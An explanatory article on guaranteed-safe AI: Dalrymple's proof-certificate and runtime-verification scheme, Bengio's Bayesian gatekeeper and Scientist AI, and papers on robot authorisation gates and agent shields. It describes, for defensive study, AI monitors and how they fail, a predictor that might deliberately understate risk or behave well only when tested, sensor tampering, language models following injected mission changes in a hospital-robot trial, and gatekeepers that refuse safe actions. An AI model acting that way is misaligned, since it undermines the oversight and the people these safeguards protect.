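- One step can't leave this range, since half of 0.2 is 0.1, and a disturbance adds at most another 0.1.

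That settles the question for every starting point in the range and every future second, whether the number came from an engineer, a superhuman AI or a lucky guess.

If the AI had offered 0.15 instead, the checker would have rejected it, because one step can take the deviation from 0.15 to 0.175. The controller would be just as safe. A failed check shows only that this certificate doesn't prove the claim, and the search can continue with another.

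If the controller is a neural network, the hard part is proving that it cancels half the deviation. The certificate might divide the range into a thousand slices and give limits on the network's output in each slice, and the checker can recompute those limits. Dalrymple wanted a single proof language that could combine this kind of case-by-case argument with many other kinds, so that an AI could use whatever valid argument it found.

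Certificates can also establish probabilities. The thesis is mainly interested in claims of the form "if condition A is true at one time, the probability of B at a later time lies between these limits". Suppose the experts can't rule out disturbances above 0.1 Hz but are confident that the chance of one is at most one in a billion in any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the probability of at least one is at most

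$$86{,}400 \times 10^{-9} = 0.0000864.$$

The certificate then proves that the probability of an unsafe deviation within a day is at most 0.0000864, or slightly less than one in ten thousand.

### The bound over all starting conditions

What the checker has to confirm about the controller is the bound from the first section, which has to hold separately for every plausible starting condition. Dalrymple draws it as a diagram. Written out in full, it is

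$$\forall C \in I:\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Unsafe}(A,C)\big] \le p.$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $A$ is the AI system that the operator wants to deploy.
- $C$ is one set of starting conditions, for example the charge in each battery and which lines are out of service, and $\forall C \in I$ means "for every $C$ in the family $I$".
- $\mathrm{Unsafe}(A,C)$ is 1 if the course of events that follows from running $A$ under $C$ turns out unsafe, and 0 if it doesn't.
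- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over whatever is still left to chance once $C$ is fixed. The average of something that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so this is the probability of an unsafe outcome.
- $p$ is the highest probability that people have agreed to accept.

Wind has a long record, so experts can include it in the average. Whether an attacker has tampered with a relay is a matter of Knightian uncertainty, so they put a tampered relay into $I$ instead. A one-in-a-million chance of tampering would hardly affect an average, but once tampering is in $I$, the controller has to stay within the limit even when tampering is certain.

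People write and review $I$ along with the rest of the specification. The proof doesn't cover any condition they leave out, but if they include every condition they can imagine, there may be no controller that is both useful and provably safe.

### Counting only the harm the AI causes

The bound still needs a definition of "unsafe". The thesis gives an example for harm to people:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\left[\begin{aligned}\exists v{:}V\;\; &\mathrm{Harmed}(v)\big(\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto \mathrm{AIController})(\omega)\big)\\ \wedge\; \neg\,&\mathrm{Harmed}(v)\big(\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto \mathrm{DoNothing})(\omega)\big)\end{aligned}\right] < 10^{-4}$$

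It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $\omega$ settles everything that was uncertain, such as when the wind drops and which transformer fails. $\Omega$ is the collection of all such possibilities with their probabilities.
- $S$ is an empty place in the world model where a controller goes. $S \mapsto \mathrm{AIController}$ puts the AI there, and $S \mapsto \mathrm{DoNothing}$ puts in a controller that takes no action.
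- $\mathrm{WorldModel}(\ldots)(\omega)$ is the course of events that the model then predicts.
- $\mathrm{Harmed}(v)$ is true of a course of events if person $v$ comes to harm in it. $V$ is the set of people who could be harmed.
- $\exists$ means "there is at least one", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not".
- $\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}$ again turns a true-or-false statement into a probability.

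In words, the probability that the AI harms at least one person who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing must be below one in ten thousand. Both runs of the model use the same $\omega$, so the wind and the equipment faults are identical and only the AI's behaviour differs.

Here is how the formula would treat four possible futures on a grid:

| What happens | Harmed with the AI acting | Harmed with the AI doing nothing | Does it count? |
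|---|---|---|---|
| A storm cuts the only line to a village | The villagers | The villagers | No |
| The AI shuts a gas plant, then the wind drops | A hospital patient | Nobody | Yes |
| A generator fails and the AI covers the gap | Nobody | A hospital patient | No |
| The AI moves a blackout from the east of a city to the west | A patient in the west | A patient in the east | Yes |

The last future counts because the formula looks at one person at a time, so saving someone in the east doesn't cancel out harm to someone in the west. An AI can therefore prevent a great deal of harm and still fail. Suppose there is a harmful blackout in 100 of every 10,000 futures if the AI does nothing, and in only two if it acts, but those two hit people who would otherwise have kept their power. Two in 10,000 is still over the limit. Whether this is the right way to define harm is disputed. Dalrymple revised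 the example in a later version of the thesis, which adds worst-case searches and calculations of regret to the operations a specification language would need.

### Doing nothing is not the backup

The $\mathrm{DoNothing}$ controller and the backup controller are both alternatives to the main AI, but $\mathrm{DoNothing}$ exists only in the calculation, as a baseline for deciding which harm to attribute to the AI. The backup controller is a real program that takes over real equipment when a check fails.

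Doing nothing may also be very dangerous. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, doing nothing means rolling into it, whereas the backup controller would apply the brakes. On the grid, doing nothing might mean sending no commands while demand keeps rising, whereas the backup would be the conventional dispatch program.

Mixing them up changes what the specification permits. Suppose the car's main AI also lets it roll into the obstacle, injuring the passenger. The formula doesn't count the injury, because the passenger would have been injured just the same if the AI had done nothing. If the formula used the braking controller as its baseline instead, the injury would count, because braking would have prevented it. Whoever writes the specification has to decide what "nothing" means for each machine, and if the machine is already moving, an AI that stops sending commands is a poor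 choice. The backup's own actions also have to meet the specification, and hard braking might not if it causes a collision with the car behind.

### Checking a controller once or checking each action

Dalrymple lists three routes to a controller that can pass the deployment check: counterexample-guided training, runtime verification and probabilistic shielding.

In counterexample-guided training, a verifier checks the whole controller before deployment for regions of conditions where it breaks the specification. Developers add examples from those regions to the training data, retrain the controller and check it again. Once the verifier proves that the controller meets the specification, the controller can run at full speed without a verifier. This is static verification, and the frequency certificate above is a small example.

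A static proof is difficult because it has to cover every case. If 40 power lines can each be in or out of service, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. Good proofs deal with large groups of cases at once, but that isn't always possible.

Runtime verification avoids much of this work. The grid is in only one of those trillion combinations at any moment, so a verifier that runs alongside the controller only has to check what might follow from that combination after the next command. But the verifier has to finish before the command is due, the system needs a backup, and each rejected command reduces performance somewhat.

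In a footnote to the thesis, Dalrymple adopts the black-box Simplex design for this, along with its inductive proof. In his version, before each action, the verifier certifies that the backup will "very likely" still be able to recover afterwards.

Runtime verification doesn't replace the deployment check, though. The inductive proof covers the main controller, the verifier and the backup as one package.

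The words "very likely" make the guarantee weaker than black-box Simplex's, which covers every next state the model allows. If each check leaves a small chance $\varepsilon$ that the backup fails, the chance of failure over $n$ decisions can be as high as $n\varepsilon$. A grid dispatcher that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so keeping the daily chance of failure below one in ten thousand limits the risk per check to about one in 2.9 million.

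Probabilistic shielding, as the thesis uses the term, is mostly a way to train. The shields of Jansen and colleagues also restricted what an agent did after training, but Dalrymple's first idea was to build the verifier into the training process. This requires a differentiable verifier, meaning that a tiny change in the controller produces a measurable change in the verifier's result, so that training can follow the slope towards safer behaviour. He doubted that a verifier for a realistic model could be differentiable, trustworthy and fast at the same time. In the later revision, he proposes a more modest use of shielding, in which the verifier removes unsafe actions from the practice runs so that the AI doesn't waste training time on them.

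| | Counterexample-guided training | Runtime verification | Probabilistic shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the verifier runs | Before deployment | Before each action | During training |
| Main cost | Computation, which can grow exponentially with the number of components | A fast verifier, a backup, and performance lost to refusals | Very many calls to the verifier |
| What it guarantees | The controller meets the specification from every condition in $I$ | After each accepted action, the backup can very likely recover | Little by itself once training ends |

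The routes can be combined. A shield could speed up training, a static proof could cover the conditions simple enough to analyse in advance, and a runtime verifier could handle the rest. The programme's documents put more weight on runtime checks over time. The later revision lists runtime verification first, and Dalrymple's April 2025 call describes rejecting any action or plan whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

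### A guarantee with an end date

The frequency certificate put the risk over a day below one in ten thousand. After 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours, the same calculation gives exactly one in ten thousand, and the controller no longer meets the limit from then on. If every second carries some small risk, the total will usually reach the limit eventually.

In the later revision, Dalrymple asks for "finite-horizon" guarantees, which cover a fixed stretch of time. To keep a controller running after that, an operator needs a new guarantee that starts from the system's current state. His 2022 plan had something similar. According to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains that plan to other researchers, each agent would be trained for one task and given goals with a time limit. This only hints at how ARIA's version might have worked, since Dalrymple later marked the 2022 plan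 as largely outdated.

Even with daily renewal, a bound of 0.0000864 a day adds up to about 3% over a year, so a specification that gives a probability without a period is incomplete. Renewal gives people a chance to correct the model in the meantime. A grid changes whenever households install solar panels, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that engineers should assume conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI will create situations nobody has seen before. A certificate applies only to the model it was written for, so if the reviewers accept a patch, someone has to run the check again, and the old proof may fail.

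If each check covers only a short period, a dispatcher could wear out a transformer a little every day and pass every daily check until the transformer fails in the second month. To prevent this, the specification has to limit the state in which each period ends as well as what happens during it, for example by capping the total wear on each transformer. Black-box Simplex similarly requires every plan to end in a resting state.

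### Watching for a wrong model

The model might also turn out to be wrong before the period ends, so the thesis calls for monitoring even when a static proof covers the whole controller. The monitor compares incoming data with the model, especially with the assumptions that the safety proof uses.

The frequency proof, for example, depends on disturbances staying within 0.1 Hz, so the monitor should watch for larger ones. If a disturbance of 0.13 Hz arrives, the deviation can reach at most 0.23 Hz. That is still far below the 0.5 Hz limit, so there is time to alert an operator or switch to the backup. By contrast, the water-tank shield in the last section permitted every action once the environment broke the shield's assumptions.

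A monitor can't prevent harm if the first unexpected event is large enough to cause it. For example, a single disturbance of 0.7 Hz would take the grid past the limit before anyone could respond. A monitor also can't detect errors in quantities that no sensor measures.

### Who decides to deploy?

Even when a controller has a valid certificate, people still decide whether to deploy it. The thesis includes what Dalrymple calls a sociotechnical gate, in which groups of people with different interests deliberate about acceptable risks and make a go/no-go decision on every new deployment, release or publication. They would use the proven bounds to judge whether the expected benefits exceed the risks. The decision also covers research results, because a paper or model weights can't be recalled once they are public.

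The checker can't make this decision because it accepts any specification. A method for building AI that provably follows a specification works just as well for a harmful specification as for a good one, which Dalrymple considered a substantial risk if the programme succeeded. Even a well-meant specification may leave out people the system affects. For example, a flawless proof could show that a system meets a grid specification that protects hospitals and factories but doesn't mention people who depend on medical equipment at home.

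Outsiders, such as a rival company or government, may also want to check a developer's claim that its controller meets an agreed specification. The thesis suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could allow this while keeping the controller's weights secret. These are cryptographic proofs that convince someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. They need a lot of extra computation, though Dalrymple notes that the amount is falling.

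## How can a gatekeeper work when no proof is available?

ARIA's workflow needs a world model that people have reviewed and a proof certificate that refers to it, but neither exists for much of what people want AI to do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a gatekeeper that relies on data instead. It keeps a set of rival theories of how the world works and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. For each proposed action, it calculates the chance of harm under every theory that is still plausible, and it refuses the action if that chance is above a limit under any of them.

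This is a looser version of guaranteed safe AI. The world model is a probability distribution over theories, the specification is a yes-or-no variable $H$ for harm, and the verifier compares a bound on the probability of $H$ with the limit. Developers don't have to define harm formally, but they need data that is informative about it. Bengio and colleagues leave the source of that data to future work.

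### A battery and three theories

Suppose the grid dispatcher wants to shut down a gas plant and rely on a battery. If the battery then cuts out, a district loses power. Engineers have three theories, which they initially treat as equally likely. Such a battery cuts out 0.1%, 1% or 20% of the time when suddenly called on. (All numbers are invented.) The operator has called on the battery ten times with the gas plant still running, so that a failure would have been harmless, and the battery worked every time.

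Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's starting probability (its prior) by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Each rescaled result is that theory's posterior.

| Theory: how often the battery cuts out | Probability of ten successes | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 49.5% |
| 1% | 0.904 | 45.2% |
| 20% | 0.107 | 5.4% |

Suppose the limit is a 2% chance of harm. The average risk over the three theories is

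$$0.495 \times 0.1\% + 0.452 \times 1\% + 0.054 \times 20\% \approx 1.6\%,$$

so a gatekeeper that uses the average allows the shutdown. The cautious gatekeeper uses the highest risk under any plausible theory. The third theory still has a 5.4% chance of being true, and under it the risk is 20%, so the cautious gatekeeper refuses.

The average also depends heavily on the prior. If the engineers had started with a probability of one half for the third theory and a quarter for each of the others, the average would be 2.5%, which is over the limit.

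Theories are ranked from most to least probable, and a theory is in the plausible set if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The designer chooses $\alpha$, and a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more theories in the set. The third theory ranks last, so its combined posterior is 1 and it stays in the set as long as its own posterior is at least $\alpha$.

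Further successes would eventually remove it. How many it takes depends on the rule:

| Rule | Successes in a row before it allows the shutdown | Chance that the bound is never too low |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 7 | at least 70% |
| Average | 9 | no guarantee |
| Cautious, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 18 | at least 97% |
| Cautious, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 29 | at least 99.7% |
| Cautious, $\alpha = 0.0001$ | 40 | at least 99.97% |

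Each tenfold cut in $\alpha$ requires 11 more successes, and until then the gatekeeper refuses a plan that may be perfectly safe. The cautious rule isn't always stricter than the average. In the first row, where $\alpha = 0.1$, it allows the shutdown earlier because it drops the third theory completely while that theory still has a 9.8% chance of being true.

### The two bounds

The percentages in the last column come from the more general of two results. The simpler result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no two theories are the same distribution, and that the true theory $\tau^*$ is in the set of theories with a prior above zero. The set may be infinite, provided its members can be listed one by one. Then the posterior of $\tau^*$ tends to 1, and from some point on $\tau^*$ is always the most probable theory.

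The bound on harm follows in two steps. Let $D$ be the data, and let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Once $\tau^*$ is the most probable theory,

$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,P(H \mid \tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,P(H \mid \tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,P(H \mid \tau^*).$$

The first inequality is true because $\tau^*$ has the highest posterior, and the second because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ shows that the risk under $\tilde\tau$ is at least the true risk. In the battery example, this rule would allow the shutdown after 15 successes. But the bound holds only after enough data, and the result doesn't specify how much.

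An agent's data are rarely independent, because what it observes depends on what it did earlier. Without independence, the true theory may never become the most probable one, but Bengio and colleagues show that its probability is unlikely to fall very far. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory $\tau^*$ never drops below $\delta$ times its prior. The proof uses the inverse of the posterior, $1/P(\tau^* \mid D)$. When the data come from $\tau^*$, this quantity doesn't rise on average, so by a standard inequality the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$.

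So if the designer chooses $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, the true theory stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it is in the set,

$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} P(H \mid x, \tau, D)$$

for every action and situation $x$. In the battery example the prior is one third, so $\alpha = 0.01$ gives 97%. As a check, if the third theory is true, the chance of 18 successes in a row is 1.8%, which is within the 3% allowed for error.

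The 3% covers all decisions together, so it doesn't grow as the agent acts. But the risks the gatekeeper accepts still add up, as they do with probabilistic shields.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms. Each of the ten arms had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features counted towards the reward. Each pull's reward was the number of listed features the arm had, plus random noise. The agent started with all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists as equally likely theories. It chose arms partly at random, favouring those it expected to give higher rewards.

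If a single reward exceeded a fixed level, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The level was about equal to the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted up to 25 pulls, and each version of the gatekeeper ran for 10,000 episodes.

A gatekeeper that used the true theory had almost no explosions when the limit on risk was low. At a limit of 10% per pull it had many, because 25 pulls at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion. The gatekeeper that used the average had none at low limits and many at higher ones, and it generally earned less reward than the one that used the true theory.

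The results for the plausible set depended strongly on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the gatekeeper rarely refused and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it refused almost everything, so explosions and reward were both low. At values in between, it did about as well as the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The rule based on $\tilde\tau$ was about as conservative as a very small $\alpha$, although it assumes independent data, which was false here.

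The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious bound beats a plain average. The bound does offer a guarantee, but with 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, close to the extreme where the gatekeeper refuses nearly everything.

In a separate test without refusals or explosions, larger values of $\alpha$ gave a high enough bound much more often than the theory guaranteed. But for actions whose true risk was 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave a bound that was too low. The good overall result came from the less dangerous actions, where an error matters less.

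### Theories that data can't rule out

In the battery example, the gatekeeper eventually stops refusing as the operator runs more tests. More tests of the same kind would not help if the engineers added a fourth theory, that the battery always works while the gas plant is running and always fails when the plant is off. Every test so far took place with the plant running, so this theory predicts the data perfectly. Unless its prior was tiny, it stays in the plausible set however many such tests the operator runs, and the gatekeeper never allows the shutdown.

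Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems and suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Here, an operator could test the fourth theory directly by shutting the plant down on a quiet night with a second plant on standby.

Keeping such theories can also help the gatekeeper prevent sensor tampering. Suppose one theory defines $H$ as harm occurring and another defines it as a sensor recording harm. No data can separate them as long as the sensor works, but both stay in the set if $\alpha$ is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the gatekeeper can then refuse the first attempt.

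### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Nobody can list every theory of the world and update them all exactly, so the plan is to train a neural network to estimate the result. In 2025, Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts and explains but has no goals, and Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. He compares the system to a psychologist who can study sociopaths without behaving like one. One use is to guard an untrusted agent. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio explains that the system would estimate whether an action proposed by the agent is likely to cause harm, and the guardrail would reject the action if so.

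Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think today's models pick up goals from imitating people who have goals and from training that rewards answers for their effects on the person rating them. Their design is meant to block both.

To counter imitation, software first relabels the training data. A claim on a flat-earth website becomes "this website stated X in 2025", which is true even if X is false. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements are labelled as facts. The predictor treats X as a separate, hidden variable and has to estimate whether it is true. To address the second problem, training must not reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. People can record those effects and include them in the data for a later training run, but they must not use them to choose between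 versions of the predictor in the current run.

The guardrail compares two predictions. Let $p_1$ be the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer and $p_0$ the probability if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \;\ge\; \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold that the designer sets. With $\theta = 1$, an answer that raises the risk from 1 to 3 in 10,000 gives a difference of 1.1, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the risk from 40% to 60% gives only 0.81, so the system releases it. Like the relative shields of Jansen and colleagues, this rule is weakest when the situation is already dangerous.

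The 2026 rule also has no plausible set. It uses a single estimate that averages over theories, as in the calculation under which the battery plan passed, and relies on a conservative threshold to cover errors. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests restoring some of the caution by using a range of probabilities and testing the top of the range. The system could then deploy, abstain or defer.

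### What if the true theory is missing?

Both bounds from 2024 assume that the true theory is in the set. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen if it isn't. A coin is fair, but the set contains only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

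They reply that with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by how well they predict the data. This is only partly reassuring, because a theory can be the best available predictor of ordinary days on the grid and still be badly wrong about blackouts.

The 2026 paper requires the set to contain a correct model. In support, Bengio and colleagues argue that their theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model.

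But a theory in the set can have almost no weight. The same paper favours a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of a theory. A theory that takes 100 bits to write down, about a dozen characters of text, would have a prior of around $10^{-30}$. For 99% confidence, the 2024 bound would then need an $\alpha$ below $10^{-32}$. With $\alpha$ that small, removing the third battery theory would take about 330 successes in a row instead of 18, and the gatekeeper would have to consider a vast number of far-fetched theories before each action.

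### A learned predictor can be wrong

The second main objection is that the guarantee applies to the exact posterior, while the gatekeeper would use a neural network's estimate of it. The network might make unintentional errors, or it might understate risks on purpose because it acquired a goal in training.

Bengio and colleagues mostly address the second possibility. They group all possible predictors by the overall distance of their answers from the exact posterior. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $K$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most $K \times R$. If $R$ were one in a billion and $K$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

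The argument depends on $K$ and $R$ being small, and nobody can compute either directly. The case for a small $R$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

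They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the assumption matters a lot, because errors in a neural network often have a common cause. One mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless to lonely people, could produce most of the 10,000 errors. They answer that such a mistake would still have to coincide with the harm by chance, because nothing in training rewards it. Experiments could show that $R$ is too large, but not that it is small enough.

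The theorem does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, queries designed to fool the predictor, or the safety of any agent built around it. These are serious gaps for a gatekeeper, because an untrusted agent may search for actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem. For errors caused by limited data or computing power, both papers favour conservative margins, and the later one adds that the system should abstain when it is very uncertain. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes backing up the predictor with other controls that are partly independent of it.

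Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, as quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a practical objection to using the untrusted agent at all, since the trusted system would then be just as capable and probably cost about as much to run. The paper also argues more generally that filters cannot reliably block everything harmful.

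The 2026 paper partly answers the first point. A predictor only estimates probabilities, so something else has to propose actions and carry them out. Bengio and colleagues would use separate code that people can audit for this. If that works well, the untrusted agent may indeed be unnecessary, and the guardrail would mainly be useful while companies still sell such agents.

### What LawZero has produced

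LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World. It has since announced a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail tool that companies can attach to existing models, and it hopes to work with firms such as the Canadian AI developer Cohere.

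Its published work is still mainly theory. The 2026 safety case sets requirements for relabelling the training data but gives no algorithm for it and leaves the main experiments to future work. It also says the predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, because the safety argument relies on training with relabelled data throughout. Fine-tuning an existing model could provide evidence for the approach, but the argument wouldn't cover a guardrail made that way.

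Another paper LawZero lists reports an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could often answer perfectly. One of the disturbances was dropout, a technique that developers have used in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This supports the worry that a system could behave well only in training or tests, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

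### After a refusal

In the bandit experiment, the agent picks another arm when the gatekeeper refuses one, and the episode ends if the gatekeeper refuses them all. The agent then loses only the rewards it would have earned. LawZero's announcement of the safety case also describes the guardrail as blocking harmful actions, but blocking an action doesn't determine what a machine already in motion should do next.

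The 2026 paper is more explicit. Bengio and colleagues assume in their calculation that withholding an answer is safe, which is reasonable for many questions but less so when, for example, a doctor needs a warning about a drug. When the guardrail judges actions instead of answers, they say the system needs a conservative default action or policy to replace a refused one. They assume such a default is available without designing it, though the designer of a Simplex system has to build one.

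The same uncertainty applies to the default. In the battery example, the default is to keep the gas plant running, and a fourth theory might predict that the plant is about to fail. If the cautious bound is above 2% for both options, the gatekeeper has to refuse both, even though one of them has to happen.

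## Is there a usable fallback for general-purpose tasks?

When a gatekeeper blocks a dispatcher from shutting down a gas plant, the plant keeps running, and the operator knows roughly how risky that is. An AI that runs a company's servers or answers patients' questions has no such obvious default. Dalrymple and colleagues still require a trustworthy backup suited to the domain, since switching the AI off may be unsafe.

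An operator might need the backup if the verifier rejects an action or a monitor detects that the world model no longer fits the data. A guarantee may also expire before anyone verifies the system for another period. In that case, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that operations shut down or move to a safe mode.

A wrong model is the hardest of these to deal with, since a backup can't rely on the model that has just failed. Their driving example shows one way around this. The main system has a rulebook, a ranked set of rules that can include strict limits, costs and bounds on probabilities. It must follow these rules in the scenarios its designers modelled, which cover particular kinds of weather, roads and other drivers. Outside those scenarios, a backup, or one of several levels of backup, takes over with narrower rules and weaker assumptions. Ideally, monitors start the backup before the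 main system's assumptions fail.

For example, the main system might be guaranteed to reach the destination legally and without hitting anyone, provided the road is dry and the lane markings are readable. The backup might be guaranteed only to stop without a collision, provided only that the distance sensors work and the brakes achieve some minimum performance. Because the backup doesn't have to reach the destination, its guarantee can still hold in snow.

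Dalrymple and colleagues describe eight possible uses of guaranteed safe AI, and only the driving one includes a backup. The lack of one hardly matters for some of the others. For example, a DNA synthesiser that rejects a sequence just doesn't make it. But an AI that recommends medical treatment needs a backup, and so does one that manages a geoengineering scheme, because stopping such a scheme may be more dangerous than continuing it.

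### Safe, available and good enough

A fallback has to meet three demands:

- Safety: the fallback must itself meet the safety specification.
- Availability: it must work from every state the AI may reach. This is the recoverable-state condition of the Simplex architecture, and a gatekeeper can enforce it by keeping the AI out of states where the fallback would fail.
- Usefulness: it must do enough of the job for people to tolerate it.

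A fallback can easily meet some of these requirements and miss the others. A parked car is safe but doesn't take anyone to work. An experienced surgeon is safe and useful, but not available to a patient six hours from the hospital.

A fallback's usefulness affects safety as well as convenience, because people probably won't keep a fallback they find intolerable in place for long. If every refusal stops a factory for an hour, for example, the manager has a strong reason to loosen the check or switch it off.

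### Doing nothing

If an AI proposes a change to a payroll program and the gatekeeper refuses to merge it, the old program keeps running unchanged. Doing nothing is a safe fallback here, and it remains available until the change is merged. It is also good enough, unless the change was an urgent repair.

For medical advice, by contrast, withholding an answer can cause harm. Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks an AI whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The AI drafts a warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, but the gatekeeper can't verify the answer and withholds it. The patient may well take the ibuprofen. The harm formula in Dalrymple's thesis would not count any resulting injury, because it compares the AI with one that does nothing. So the system could meet its specification even though its fallback harms people.

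Doing nothing can also stop being safe partway through a task. If the gatekeeper refuses to let an AI start moving a company's customer records to a new database, everything stays as it was. But if it stops the AI halfway through, neither the old database nor the new one will have all the records. The gatekeeper therefore has to consider the fallback before it allows the first step.

### Stopping and calling a person

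If an AI has negotiated a supply contract and the gatekeeper refuses to let it sign, the draft can wait until a manager has read it. This works well because the delay does little harm and the manager can judge the contract.

Human review works less well as a fallback when refusals are frequent. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the gatekeeper refuses 1% of them, a person has 100 actions to review. At five minutes each, that takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is more than a standard eight-hour working day. Cutting the refusal rate to 0.1% would reduce the work to 50 minutes, so one person could review the refusals from nine agents.

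Reviewers may also stop paying attention. If one in a thousand refused actions is dangerous, someone who reviews 100 a day will see a dangerous one about every ten days, and by then they may be approving everything out of habit.

Active cyber defence often leaves no time to consult a human. Suppose an intruder is copying files from a company's network. The defending AI proposes to disconnect a server, but the gatekeeper blocks the action because the server also handles customers' orders. Stopping the AI doesn't stop the attack, so the intruder keeps copying files for the twenty minutes it takes the engineer on call to answer.

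An attacker can also use the fallback to cause harm. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) studies robots that carry out plans written by a language model. An operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, and an expiry time. One gate checks every proposed action against the signed mission, and another checks whether it is physically safe. The robot acts only if the action passes both.

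In one of their scenarios, a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a notice that Station 101 is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The new route is physically safe, but the operator didn't authorise it, so the gate rejects it. The robot can then stop, ask the operator, or accept a newly signed mission. In 240 attack trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, the models followed an injected change to the mission 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions.

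The medicine may still arrive late, because an attacker who can't redirect the robot may be able to keep it stopped with false warnings. Chepuri and Srivastava count forced stops, delays and loops as attacks in their own right, but they treat the robot's ability to make progress as separate from safety and authorisation. Their theorem about the two gates covers only the actions the robot executes, so it also holds for a robot that never moves.

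Their design puts an emergency controller in the trusted part of the system, together with the gates, the clock and the software that estimates the robot's state. This placement is sensible because an attacker may control the language model. But the theorems cover signatures, permissions and logs, and don't establish that the emergency controller can reach a safe state from whatever state the robot is in after a refusal.

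### A certificate that assumes stopping is safe

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a shield whose fallback is to stop and call a person. The shield limits the probability that an agent does irreversible harm during one task. This limit applies to any language model behind the shield, so an operator can replace the model without recalculating the limit.

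The full state of a language-model agent is its transcript, which contains everything it has read and done so far. The number of possible transcripts is unlimited, so Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts that engineers choose. In their file-system test, the facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has issued a destructive command. These four facts give at most 16 states, however long the transcript is. For each state, the shield lists the types of tool call it permits, which always include HALT, a call that ends the task and hands control to a person.

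The method makes four main assumptions:

- Once the state and the action are known, the rest of the transcript has no effect on what happens next.
- Harm is permanent.
- HALT is safe from every state in which harm has not already happened.
- The environment responds to a tool call in the same way whichever model made it.

A program estimates from past logs how often each action leads to each state. It then calculates an upper bound on the risk one step at a time:

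$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\; \max_{q \in C(s,a)}\; \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

$\bar V_k(s)$ is the bound on the probability of harm within $k$ steps of state $s$. For every $k$, it is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. When $k=0$, it is also 0 in every other safe state. $D(s)$ is the list of permitted actions, and $C(s,a)$ contains every set of outcome probabilities consistent with the logs. The first maximum takes the most dangerous permitted action at each step, so the bound holds whichever model chooses the actions. The second takes the least favourable probabilities.

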